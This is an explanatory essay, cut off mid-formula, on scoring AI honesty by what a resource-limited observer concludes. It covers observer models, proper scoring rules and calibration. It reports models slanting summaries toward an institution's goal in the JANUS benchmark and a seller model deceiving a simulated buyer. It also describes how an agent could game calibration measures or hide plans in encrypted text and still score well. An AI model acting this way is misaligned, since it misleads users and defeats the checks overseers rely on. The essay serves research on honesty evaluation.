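# Judging an AI's honesty by what a resource-limited observer concludes

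## Why it matters which observer is assumed

An honesty objective is a rule that scores what an AI system communicates. Developers can use the score to compare systems, or they can train a system to raise it. The agent is the AI system that sends a message, such as an answer, a summary, a warning or a report on its own work. The observer is whoever receives the message and draws a conclusion from it. In this field, a conclusion is the set of probabilities that the observer assigns to the possible answers to a question after receiving the message. For example, a patient might read an AI-written summary of a treatment and conclude that the treatment is 80% likely to help.

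Some honesty objectives depend only on what the agent says, or only on what it believes. Others depend on what the observer ends up believing, so they need an assumption about who the observer is. That assumption can determine the whole score, because the same message may disclose everything to one observer and almost nothing to another.

### Truth, sincerity and accurate belief

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant when the last train home leaves. We can judge the reply by whether it is true, or by whether it is sincere, meaning that it matches what the assistant believes. An assistant that relies on an outdated timetable and gives the wrong time is sincere but says something false, while one that makes up a time may happen to say something true without being sincere.

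A more demanding standard requires the reply to leave the traveller with accurate beliefs. "The timetable lists a train at 23:40" can be true, and the assistant can believe it, while knowing that the operator cancelled the train an hour ago. The reply fails this standard because the traveller goes to the station expecting a train.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for judging an AI system's statements without regard to the listener's reaction. They call a system broadly truthful if it avoids lying, avoids using true statements to mislead, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They want AI systems to meet this standard but think it is too vague to serve as a rule, because developers could not tell what it required and no institution could apply it evenly. So they propose a less demanding standard, narrow truthfulness, which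 only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods. The system's reasons for making a statement do not matter under this standard, and neither does any particular listener's reaction. The system may also stay silent nearly all the time. Because nobody knows every truth, the working version forbids "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

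Their objection to judging effects is largely practical. A rule against damaging falsehoods would require investigators to trace events well beyond the statement, and it would miss victims who never discovered the deception. They also object to relying on sincerity alone. They call sincerity "honesty", although in ordinary usage an honest person also doesn't try to create beliefs she thinks are false. A sincerity rule requires some way to read an AI system's beliefs, and a strict one gives the system an incentive to come to believe a false statement if making it earns reward.

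The reply about the cancelled train passes the narrow test. For cases like this, Evans and colleagues propose truthfulness amplification, in which the listener asks follow-up questions. The traveller could ask whether a knowledgeable third party would find the reply misleading, and a system that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to answer yes or conspicuously decline to answer. This protects a traveller who already suspects something and has time to pursue it, but it does little for one who is hurrying to the station.

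Even narrow truthfulness uses a small model of an ordinary listener, which covers what people take the words to mean but not what they go on to infer. To judge "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", an evaluator has to decide whether "biggest" means tallest, which Everest is, or largest by volume, which it isn't. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading for accuracy and weighting it by how likely a listener is to take the sentence that way. If 90% of listeners would hear "tallest", and the two readings score 1 and 0, the sentence gets 0.9.

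### The ideal observer

An objective that scores inferences has to specify how good the observer is at making them. The simplest choice is the ideal observer, who draws every inference the message supports, without error and without using any resources. Ideal observers with the same background knowledge all reach the same conclusion, so nobody has to decide whose abilities to copy. This removes much of the vagueness that worried Evans and colleagues.

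Formal theories of knowledge make the same idealisation. On the standard approach, a reasoner considers a set of possible worlds and knows a fact if the fact holds in all of them. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, set out what follows from this. Write Kφ for "the reasoner knows φ". Then the following formula is always true:

$$(K\varphi \land K(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K\psi$$

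If the reasoner knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then she knows ψ. She also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possible world. Together these mean that she knows everything her knowledge implies, however long the chain of steps. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. No person comes close to meeting it. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

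A small example shows the consequences for honesty. An agent knows which of 100 lockers, numbered 1 to 100, holds a key, and it sends this message: "The key is in the locker whose number is the smaller prime factor of 8,633." Since 8,633 is 89 × 97, the key is in locker 89. The message is true, and the agent believes it. An ideal observer opens locker 89 straight away, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so the key is in locker 89 in every world where the message is true. For this observer, the message is as informative as "The key is in locker 89."

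A person with ten seconds is not much better off than before. She might see that the smaller factor must be a prime below 93, since 93 × 93 already exceeds 8,633, which leaves 24 lockers. She can rule out 2, 3 and 5 from the digits, but she has no reason to prefer any of the remaining 21, so she puts just under 5% on locker 89. With a pencil and a few minutes, she would find the factor by trying 7, 11, 13 and so on up to 89. Someone who notices that 8,633 is 93² − 4² finds it at once, because a difference of two squares factors as (93 − 4)(93 + 4). So what an observer can conclude depends on the methods she knows as well as the time she has, and knowing the right method can save much of that time.

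Aaronson discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could readily name the prime factors of 1,591, even though both answers have the same content. A theory based only on content cannot distinguish the easy question from the hard one.

If the number is long enough, even a computer doesn't help. Suppose the message is now "the last two digits of the smaller prime factor of N", where N is the product of two large primes. In September 2026 an engineer, Eric Lu, factored a 260-digit N of this kind. The job took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Modern encryption keys commonly use an N of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits according to Chip's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026).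 Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring a number this size would take roughly ten billion times the effort of the 260-digit one. No publicly known method on ordinary computers would finish in a reasonable time. Anyone trying to find the locker can work out only that a large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which leaves 40 lockers.

The probability that each observer can put on the right locker is then:

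| Message | Ideal observer | Person with ten seconds | Person with a day and a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Locker 89" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller prime factor of 8,633 | 100% | about 5% | 100% |
| Last two digits of the smaller prime factor of a 617-digit number | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

An objective that assumes the ideal observer gives all three messages the same score, so an agent has no reason to prefer the plain one. Nor does it have a reason to explain, summarise or show working, since an observer who sees every consequence gains nothing from these. An agent could answer a patient's question about side effects by attaching the complete trial data. It could also publish its plans in encrypted form next to the public key, because the key and the encrypted text together determine the plain text, and the ideal observer would read it. Halpern and Pucella mention security as a field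 where omniscience is clearly the wrong assumption, because analysts want to reason about adversaries who cannot factor large numbers, and such adversaries are not logically omniscient.

### When all the facts are on the page

Messages that state every fact in plain words but present the facts misleadingly are much more common than messages that hide something behind arithmetic. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this kind of misleading presentation in language models. It has 160 scenarios across eight domains, including finance, health care and law. Each scenario describes a recipient with a decision to make and supplies six facts, three that favour what some institution wants and three that weigh against it.

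Twelve model configurations (some the same model with and without a reasoning mode) each wrote two summaries per scenario from the same facts in the same order. The neutral instruction was to write a concise decision-support summary using only those facts. The goal-directed instruction gave the model a job at the institution and stated what the institution wanted, such as more enrolments. Neither instruction included a request to deceive anyone.

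In one scenario, a family is comparing health-insurance plans. Both summaries mention all six facts. The neutral summary lists an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 and ends with a warning that costs may be unpredictable. The goal-directed summary gives the maximum as "just $8,900" and describes the exclusion of out-of-network care except in listed emergencies as an "emergency safety net". It also credits that exclusion with keeping premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. A test of narrow truthfulness could catch this unsupported claim, but not the word "just".

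The pattern held across the benchmark. Giannouris and colleagues measured selection as the share of favourable facts that a summary included minus the share of adverse ones. The goal-directed instruction changed this measure by between −0.004 and 0.031, depending on the model. One fact is worth a third of a point on that scale, so the largest shift is less than a tenth of a fact per summary. For framing, a language model graded the wording of each statement of a fact as favouring the institution's goal (1), neutral (0) or unfavourable to it (−1). The average grade rose by 0.146 to 0.305, which was statistically significant for all 12 configurations. Favourable facts also moved towards the front of the summaries, significantly for 11 of the 12. Omission was a small part of what changed, though about 7% of goal-directed summaries lacked at least one fact, against 3% of neutral ones.

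If both summaries contain the six facts and nothing else of substance, an ideal observer reaches the same view of the insurance plan from either. The amount is $8,900 in both, and the order of the facts is no evidence about the plan. At most, she learns from the slant that the writer wanted the family to enrol. The slant can only matter to readers who give extra weight to what comes first, or who judge from the tone how worried they should be.

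JANUS scored features of the text and did not directly measure whether the framing mattered to any reader. The size of the framing effect also depends on the grader. With a different model as judge, the shift for one configuration went from 0.185 to 0.294, though the direction stayed the same. People took part in one check of whether the scores tracked anything misleading. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries, half with the highest scores on the benchmark and half with the lowest, without knowing which instruction had produced which summary. They picked the goal-directed summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgements for the high-scoring pairs and 7 of 50 for the low-scoring pairs.

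That is reasonable support for the scores, though from a small sample. But the annotators had the complete list of facts and were judging how a summary would strike someone else. Nobody in the study read a single summary without that list and then stated their own probabilities or made the decision. Slanted text plausibly misleads readers, but in JANUS this remains an inference.

The low rate of omission may also be partly due to the set-up, since a model asked to summarise six short facts has little reason to leave any out. Omission seems more important in public writing. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public discourse, lists omission, exaggeration and unsupported inference among the prevalent ways of misleading. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which examines previews of news stories, reports that adding a little missing background is often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

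*RCMN* also distinguishes between the conclusion a reader is likely to draw from a text and the conclusion the evidence warrants. When the text contains all the evidence, an ideal observer always draws the warranted conclusion, so a score that assumes an ideal observer cannot detect any difference between the two. A bounded observer, who has limited time, attention, memory, knowledge or reasoning depth, can miss the warranted conclusion, as real readers do. *RCMN* proposes scoring an agent's message by what a bounded observer would conclude from it.

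## The objective: scoring the observer's conclusion

To score a message by what a reader concludes from it, a developer needs a formal account of how the reader reaches that conclusion. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives one for language models that write long answers. In its example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note about a patient, and this note is the message, z. Later the doctor faces a question x, such as which condition the patient has, without knowing the correct answer y. She uses the note to assign probabilities to the possible answers, say 20% to condition A and 80% to condition B. These probabilities are her conclusion, denoted f(x, z). The function f represents the observer. It takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each answer.

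A scoring rule S compares the conclusion with the correct answer and returns a number. The conclusion score is the average of that number:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(f(x,z),\,y)\big]$$

The average runs over the weighted questions in the question set, their answers, and the messages the agent might send. The message enters the formula only through f, so its length, its tone and even the truth of its sentences matter only if they change what the observer concludes.

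### Three messages about a parcel

The two most widely used scoring rules, according to *Beyond calibration* (2022), are the Brier score and the log loss. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the probability the observer gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier loss is (q − y)². The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and an observer who gave the correct answer 50% has a loss of one bit. Lower losses are better, so S is the loss with its sign reversed.

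Suppose an online shop's AI assistant thinks a parcel is 60% likely to arrive by Friday, and that this estimate is sound. A customer asks whether it will come in time. If she ends up at probability q, her expected Brier loss is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = 0.24 + (q-0.6)^2$$

The 0.24 stays the same whatever the assistant writes, because nobody knows what will happen to the parcel. The rest depends on how far the customer's probability is from 60%. The assistant could write "It should arrive", which she takes to mean 90%, or "60%", which she takes at face value. It could also send a table of 500 past deliveries on the same route. A careful reader could work out that 60% came on time, but the customer gives up after a few rows and stays at 50%.

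| Message | Customer's probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It should arrive" | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| "60%" | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Table of 500 deliveries | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

An ideal observer would get 0.6 from the table and have a loss of 0.24, the same as from the plain figure. With the customer as observer, the plain figure is slightly better than the table and much better than the vague assurance.

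"60%" comes out best because both rules are proper. If p is the true distribution over the answers, then for every other distribution p̂,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(p,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(\hat p,y)]$$

Both rules are also strictly proper, meaning that only p reaches the maximum. Many measures that look reasonable lack this property. If the loss were the distance between q and y instead of its square, the customer's expected loss would be 0.42 after "It should arrive" and 0.48 after "60%". The assistant would do best by making her certain that the parcel was coming.

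The two proper rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier loss on a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, but the log loss is infinite if the observer gave the correct answer a probability of zero. Band and colleagues trained with the log rule but did not evaluate with it, because their readers sometimes gave the correct answer zero probability.

### Where the loss comes from

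Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a result about classifiers that also explains an observer's loss. A classifier reduces many features of a case to a few probabilities and can lose information on the way. An agent does much the same when it reduces what it knows to a message. Let K be all the information the agent has, including the question and the message, and let C be the ideal observer's conclusion from the message. The expected log loss then has three parts:

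$$\mathbb{E}[-\log f(x,z)_y] = \underbrace{H(Y\mid K)}_{\text{what the agent cannot know}} + \underbrace{I(Y;K\mid X,Z)}_{\text{what the message leaves out}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(x,z))\big]}_{\text{what the observer fails to extract}}$$

H is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone with all of the agent's information. The mutual information I is how much further that information would reduce the uncertainty of someone who had already drawn every inference from the message. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the extra loss from concluding f(x, z) when the message warrants C, and it is zero only if f(x, z) and C are the same.

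The formula assumes that the observer has no information about the answer apart from the question and the message. Band and colleagues approximated this by telling their human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew.

The messages about the 100 lockers show the parts separately. The agent knows which locker holds the key, so the first part is zero throughout. For the person with ten seconds, the losses in bits are:

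| Message | Agent cannot know | Message leaves out | Observer fails to extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Locker 89" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller prime factor of 8,633 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Last two digits of the smaller prime factor of a 617-digit number | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| "The key is in one of the lockers" | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

For an ideal observer, f(x, z) equals C, so the last column is zero and the first three messages tie. Only the fourth scores lower, because it withholds the number. Scoring with an ideal observer therefore detects when a message withholds information, but not when it includes information that a resource-limited observer can't extract.

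It also means that adding a page to a message can only add to what an ideal observer knows, so the middle part falls or stays the same. But a bounded observer may overlook the important line in a longer message, and then what she fails to extract can grow by more than the middle part falls.

The split between the first two parts also relies on an idealisation, because the formula treats everything that follows from the agent's information, K, as known to the agent. If the agent overlooks a pattern in its own data and so doesn't report it, the formula counts the loss under "what the message leaves out", just as it would if the agent had noticed the pattern and concealed it.

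### An observer who knows the agent's habits

After reading "It should arrive," the customer put the chance of arrival at 90%. An ideal observer's conclusion would depend on when the assistant uses the phrase. If the assistant uses it when, and only when, it thinks the chance is 60%, an ideal observer who knows this habit will also put the chance at 60%. Her Brier loss is 0.24, the same as if the assistant had said 60%.

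The same goes for an assistant that always writes "90%" when it believes 60%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the best way to correct a forecaster's stated probabilities is to replace each one with how often the event actually happens when the forecaster states it. An ideal observer with a full record of the assistant's behaviour makes this correction, so exaggeration that is consistent enough to undo does not lower the assistant's score.

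The observer's loss is higher when the assistant uses one phrase for different cases. Suppose it writes "It should arrive" equally often for parcels with a 60% chance of arriving and parcels with a 90% chance. If she has only the phrase to go on, her best estimate for every parcel is 75%. Her average Brier loss is then 0.1875, compared with 0.165 if the assistant had used a separate phrase for each group. The extra loss comes from information missing from the message, so she can't remove it by reinterpreting the phrase.

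*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a related case from biology. A predator imitates its prey's mating signal, and the prey adapts until it no longer takes the signal as evidence of a mate. The essay discusses whether the signal still deceives anyone after this adaptation. By an ideal observer's score, the prey's belief is no longer wrong, but the signal has become useless because mates and predators both send it.

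Human listeners can make some of these corrections. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that the speaker wants to persuade her and discounts what she hears. In this model weak evidence can even backfire, since a speaker with stronger evidence would have presented it. But the listener needs some idea of how biased the speaker is. If the shop's customer is dealing with the assistant for the first time, she may read "90%" as 90%, which gives her an expected loss of 0.33. A bounded observer can be given as much experience of the agent as real users have, and the objective then penalizes the agent for any exaggeration those users would fail to correct.

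### Calibration is too weak on its own

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated, with respect to a given reader, if its texts lead that reader to calibrated conclusions. In the strictest version, for every probability distribution p over the answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_y \mid f(x,z)=p\big] = p$$

where **1**_y is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other. Among all the cases in which the reader concludes "70% A, 30% B", A has to be correct 70% of the time and B 30%. A weaker version, confidence calibration, only checks the answer that the reader considers most likely.

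The definition applies to a model and a reader together. If an assistant writes "probably" for parcels that arrive 70% of the time, it is calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 70% and miscalibrated for one who takes it to mean 90%. The definition therefore tests what people come away believing, which is what matters. Band and colleagues also point out that someone with calibrated probabilities can correctly estimate, on average, the losses from a given way of making decisions.

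A strictly proper scoring rule reaches its maximum when a reader's conclusions always match the true probabilities, and a model that achieves this is linguistically calibrated. But a linguistically calibrated model may still fall short of that maximum. In an example adapted from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of all parcels are local and arrive on time 90% of the time, while the other half come from overseas and arrive on time 10% of the time. An assistant that tells every customer "50%" is perfectly calibrated, because half of all parcels arrive on time. Its Brier loss is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from leaving out information it had about where each parcel came from.

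Band and colleagues mention the same weakness in the measure they used for evaluation, expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bins by the probability of the reader's top answer, then averages the gap in each bin between that probability and the share of top answers that were correct. A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would have zero error. They therefore also reported accuracy and plotted confidence against accuracy across the whole range, where such a model would appear as a single point.

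An agent trained only to lower its calibration error may have an incentive to become uninformative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that, on a finite sample, always predicting the base rate gives a lower error than reporting the true probabilities on every earlier calibration measure. An honest forecaster uses many different probabilities, and the chance deviations at each one add up, whereas they partly cancel under a single constant forecast.

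The agent could also lower its calibration error by giving forecasts it doesn't believe. Suppose it gives a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 fair coin flips, and 47 come up heads. If it then gives 50% to six events that it knows will happen, 53 of its 106 forecasts at 50% have come true, and its error at that level is zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecaster can reach zero calibration error by misreporting in this way. It also proves that no measure for forecasts made one after another can fully remove the incentive to misreport and still meet two basic requirements, completeness and soundness. Basing the measure on the reader's decisions doesn't solve the problem either. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that one such measure, U-Calibration, encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

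A proper score is a safer objective than calibration, but calibration is still useful for diagnosis because it distinguishes misleading confidence from ignorance.

### The truth or the agent's belief

The formula scores the observer against the correct answer, so luck has a large effect on any single case. If the parcel does arrive, the customer who heard "It should arrive" has a Brier loss of 0.01 and the one who heard "60%" has a loss of 0.16. The misleading message scores better in 60% of cases but worse on average, so a developer needs many cases to see that it is worse.

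The alternative is to score the observer against the agent's own probability. The customer's 90% estimate is then 30 points from the assistant's, whatever happens on Friday. This method can judge a single message and is closer to the ordinary sense of honesty. But Evans and colleagues' objections to sincerity rules apply to it, because it depends on reading the agent's beliefs and can reward the agent for changing them.

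If the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, the two methods agree on average. They differ when the agent is mistaken. Suppose parcels the assistant puts at 60% arrive 80% of the time. Outcome scoring gives "60%" a loss of 0.20, when the lowest possible loss is 0.16, so training would push the assistant towards "80%". But "60%" gets a perfect score when judged against the assistant's belief. Outcome scoring mixes the agent's honesty with its competence, and a poor score alone doesn't show which was lacking.

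In some experiments, what is true and what the AI has reason to believe are the same, so the choice between them hardly arises. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model played the seller of a house and talked to a simulated buyer. The seller's instructions listed the house's true features.

### The final conclusion or the change

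Abdulhai and colleagues also took account of where the buyer started. They define belief misalignment as

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

where φ lists the true features as ones and zeros, b₀ and b_n are the buyer's beliefs about them before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages the seller sent. The double bars add up the distances across features. A positive result means that the buyer ended further from the truth than she began.

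Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and the seller's talk of "ample storage" raises her estimate to 90%. A second buyer starts at 90% because of an old advertisement, and a different seller lowers her estimate to 70%. If the house has no garage, both buyers end up wrong, but only the first seller made a buyer's belief less accurate. This difference shows up in the change in belief but not in the final belief alone.

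Subtracting the starting point doesn't affect an agent's choice of what to tell one observer, because the starting point is the same for every message. The subtraction matters when a developer compares agents whose observers had different starting points, or treats zero as the line between misleading and harmless. A seller who says nothing to the buyer at 90% gets zero, even if one sentence would have corrected her. Dividing by n also means that a seller who does the same damage over twice as many messages gets half the score.

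The measure uses plain distances, which would reward overconfidence in the parcel example. This does little harm in the house example, because the seller knows each feature for certain, so the best conclusion is also certain. The formula would not be safe to use for questions on which the agent is unsure.

To see which measures match human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs moved, in either direction, reached 0.738. Three measures based on the speaker's statements, without the listener's beliefs, reached between 0.584 and 0.672. This supports measuring the listener's beliefs, although with 60 dialogues the gap between the top two measures could be chance. A language model also supplied the listener's beliefs, so the result shows that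 simulated beliefs track people's ratings of deception, but not whether they match what a person would have believed.

### Accurate beliefs or good decisions

A score based on beliefs penalises an error about the colour of the van as much as an equally large error about the day of delivery, if the question set gives both equal weight. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) makes this criticism of models in which a speaker aims only at accurate beliefs, which it says have no notion of relevance. It proposes scoring the speaker by what the listener then does. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) takes the same approach to explanations. The listener has a set of possible actions and a reward for each action in each situation, and a cooperative speaker says whatever leads to the highest expected reward.

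The corresponding loss is regret, meaning how much worse the observer's action is, in expectation, than the best one given what the agent knows. Suppose the parcel is a birthday present. The customer can buy a substitute for $20, and turning up with nothing would be as bad for her as losing $60. If the chance of arrival is 60%, she should buy the substitute, because not buying has an expected cost of $24. "It should arrive" leaves her 90% confident that it will, so she doesn't buy, and her regret is $4. Both "60%" and the table lead her to buy, with no regret.

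So would the false statement "It will certainly not arrive". A score based on regret can't penalise a false belief that leads to the right action, so an agent may choose the action first and then say whatever gets the listener to take it. One of the speakers in *Extending rational models* does this. Another leaves the choice to the listener and tries to give her beliefs that serve her well across the available actions.

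Regret also depends heavily on the stakes. If turning up with nothing were only as bad as losing $30, the customer wouldn't buy a substitute after any of the three messages, and all three would have zero regret. An agent seldom knows such figures. Band and colleagues wanted to score real decisions, but they found it too difficult to trace how what people learn from a text affects the results of their choices.

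The two approaches are closely related. In the example of the $60 loss, suppose the price of a substitute is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60. The average regret is then $30 times the squared gap between the customer's probability and 60%, which is $2.70 for "It should arrive" and $0.30 for the table. So the extra Brier loss that a message causes is proportional to the average regret over a wide range of decisions. This is a good reason to score beliefs when an agent doesn't know what its users will decide.

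### Which questions to score

Every version of the score needs a question set, and there may be no neutral way to choose one. Joe Collman, a critic of the truthfulness standards that Evans and colleagues proposed, illustrates the difficulty with the remark that Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game. The remark changes the listener's guesses about dozens of things, such as how relaxed Steve is, how old he is and how he behaves at work. Some of these guesses become more accurate and others less. Almost every statement is misleading if making any guess less accurate counts as misleading. But if a statement only has to improve most guesses, a speaker can deliberately mislead on the rest.

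Whether a remark improves the listener's beliefs can depend on how the questions are weighted. Suppose Steve is relaxed, indifferent to dress codes and perfectly reliable, and the listener starts at 50% on all three questions. After the remark, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he is relaxed, a 90% chance that he is indifferent to dress codes and a 70% chance that he is unreliable. Her Brier loss falls by 0.21 on the first question and 0.24 on the second, but rises by 0.24 on the third. With equal weights, her average loss falls by 0.07. If she is thinking of hiring Steve and reliability gets 80% of the weight, her average loss rises by about 0.15. Neither the remark nor the facts about Steve determine which weights are correct.

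Scoring only the question the user asked works well for the parcel, where the customer's question is clear, but it leaves out the conclusions people often draw on points they never thought to raise. A reader who asks about a treatment's risks and gets a list of four may conclude there are no others worth knowing about. If the question set doesn't include "Are there other serious risks?", the score leaves out the most harmful error, and an agent could mislead her there without penalty.

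A stricter rule would forbid messages that make any belief less accurate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that this definition is too broad. In one of their examples, a female animal is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. An amphibious female signals that she is either terrestrial or amphibious. The signal is true, but Skyrms's definition counts it as misleading because it raises the probability of "terrestrial" from a third to a half. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds that even perfectly cooperative signalling can count as deceptive on Skyrms's account.

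A proper score handles this example better. The receiver's log loss on the question "Which of the three is she?" falls from 1.58 bits to 1, so the signal counts as an improvement. But the loss on "Is she terrestrial?" rises from 0.58 bits to 1. The score avoids Skyrms's verdict only by offsetting a loss on one question with a gain on another, which requires weighting the questions.

Another option is to consider the sender's motive. A teacher who gives a student a simplified picture of the atom leaves her with some false beliefs, and so does someone who gives her the same picture to manipulate her, but people call only the manipulator deceptive. Fallis and Lewis want an account that also covers insects, so they replace intention with benefit and call a misleading signal deceptive if the sender gains from sending it. Either test separates the manipulator from the teacher, but it requires a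 developer to establish the agent's motives or gains, which scoring conclusions was supposed to make unnecessary.

A more promising reply is to compare each message with the best one the agent could have sent at the same length. Even if every short description of Steve misleads on some point, the agent should lose marks only if an equally short one would have left the listener with more accurate beliefs overall. This answers the complaint that all statements mislead, but it doesn't supply the weights needed to judge which beliefs are "more accurate overall".

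The weights could come from the listener's decisions, so that reliability counts for more when she is hiring. That is often sensible, but whoever sets the rewards for those decisions is then making the value judgement, and must do so for users whose purposes are unknown. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* stresses that its decision problems can be very abstract, which makes the approach widely applicable but also leaves more to the judgement of whoever specifies them.

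Researchers have used whatever questions were available. Abdulhai and colleagues scored the buyer on a fixed list of five features of the house. Band and colleagues drew their questions from existing question-answering datasets, using trivia for training, and suggest that future work find questions closer to the decisions people really face. Drawing from a large pool makes it harder for an agent to tailor a message to the test, but topics that appear more often in the pool then count for more. A model trained on trivia learns to be careful about what quiz writers ask. For a parcel service, a short list of questions about dates, costs and returns would cover most of what customers rely on, and few people would dispute it. A general assistant that discusses medicine, politics and other people's characters has no such list, and whoever writes one decides which false impressions count.

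## Ways to model a limited observer

The conclusion score depends on f, the function that represents the observer. The rules of probability determine f for an ideal observer, but someone has to choose it for a bounded one. Researchers have limited the observer's computation, her reasoning about the speaker, her suspicion, the consistency of her choices and her attention. Some have used a trained language model as the observer without specifying any limit.

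### Limited computation

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer by restricting the predictors she may use. A predictor takes a message z, or no message (written ∅), and returns a probability for each answer y. The permitted set, V, might contain all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain size. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves, and predictive V-information is the amount by which the message lowers it:

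$$H_{V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

$$I_{V}(Z\to Y)=H_{V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{V}(Y\mid Z)$$

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary Shannon information and the observer is ideal.

Processing a message cannot increase its Shannon information about anything else. An ideal observer could have done the processing herself, so she learns nothing more from the result, but a bounded observer may not be able to do it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a known public key, from which an ideal observer can learn as much as from the plain text. If V contains only programs that read ordinary language, and none that decrypt text first, V-information is close to zero before decryption and higher afterwards. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.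 A score based on V-information would therefore reward an agent for translating, explaining or showing its working.

The definition uses the best predictor in V, and a real person may predict much worse. Xu and colleagues also require V to let the observer ignore the message, so reading it can never raise her expected loss. V-information is therefore never negative, which means that by this measure an agent's messages can be useless on average but not misleading.

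The best predictor is also fitted to the agent's habits, so it corrects for consistent exaggeration that a new customer would take at face value. It represents an observer with limited computing power but extensive experience of the agent. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single messages, which is the difference in log loss on one answer with and without the message and can be negative. This version uses the same fitted predictors, so it makes the same correction. A developer could avoid the correction by choosing the predictor in V that best matches people's answers instead of the correct ones.

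Once V is fixed, a developer can estimate V-information fairly easily by training predictors on samples of messages and answers. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks as the sample grows, provided V is not too complex. Choosing V is harder because there is no agreed way to translate "a person with ten seconds" into a set of functions.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit running time instead. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to data X within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

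$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log 1/P(X)\big]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can extract. The expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to her.

A pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Shannon's measure. When a generator stretches 128 secret bits into a million, the output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, because the secret determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, an observer with a realistic limit on running time finds nearly all of the output random and almost none of it structured.

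Conditional time-bounded entropy is the part of this theory that is useful for scoring a message. It is the log loss on a question for an observer who has the message and T steps. It resembles V-entropy, but the program's length also counts when choosing the best program, which favours simple methods. Epiplexity itself is less suitable. In machine learning it describes whole datasets and is roughly estimated from how a network's loss falls during training, which has no counterpart when a person reads one paragraph. It also does not measure whether the structure it captures helps with any particular question. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about verifying AI results in physics, treats V-information and epiplexity as two versions of the idea that observers with limited computing power can extract only part of what data contain.

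### Limited reasoning about the speaker

A reader may understand every sentence of a message without considering why the speaker chose it. The Rational Speech Acts model represents that kind of reasoning in steps. A literal listener, L₀, takes a message u at face value and rules out the states of the world w that contradict it. A speaker, S, chooses messages with this listener in mind. A pragmatic listener, L₁, then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

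$$L_0(w\mid u)\propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

$$S(u\mid w)\propto \exp\{\alpha\,U(u,w)\}$$

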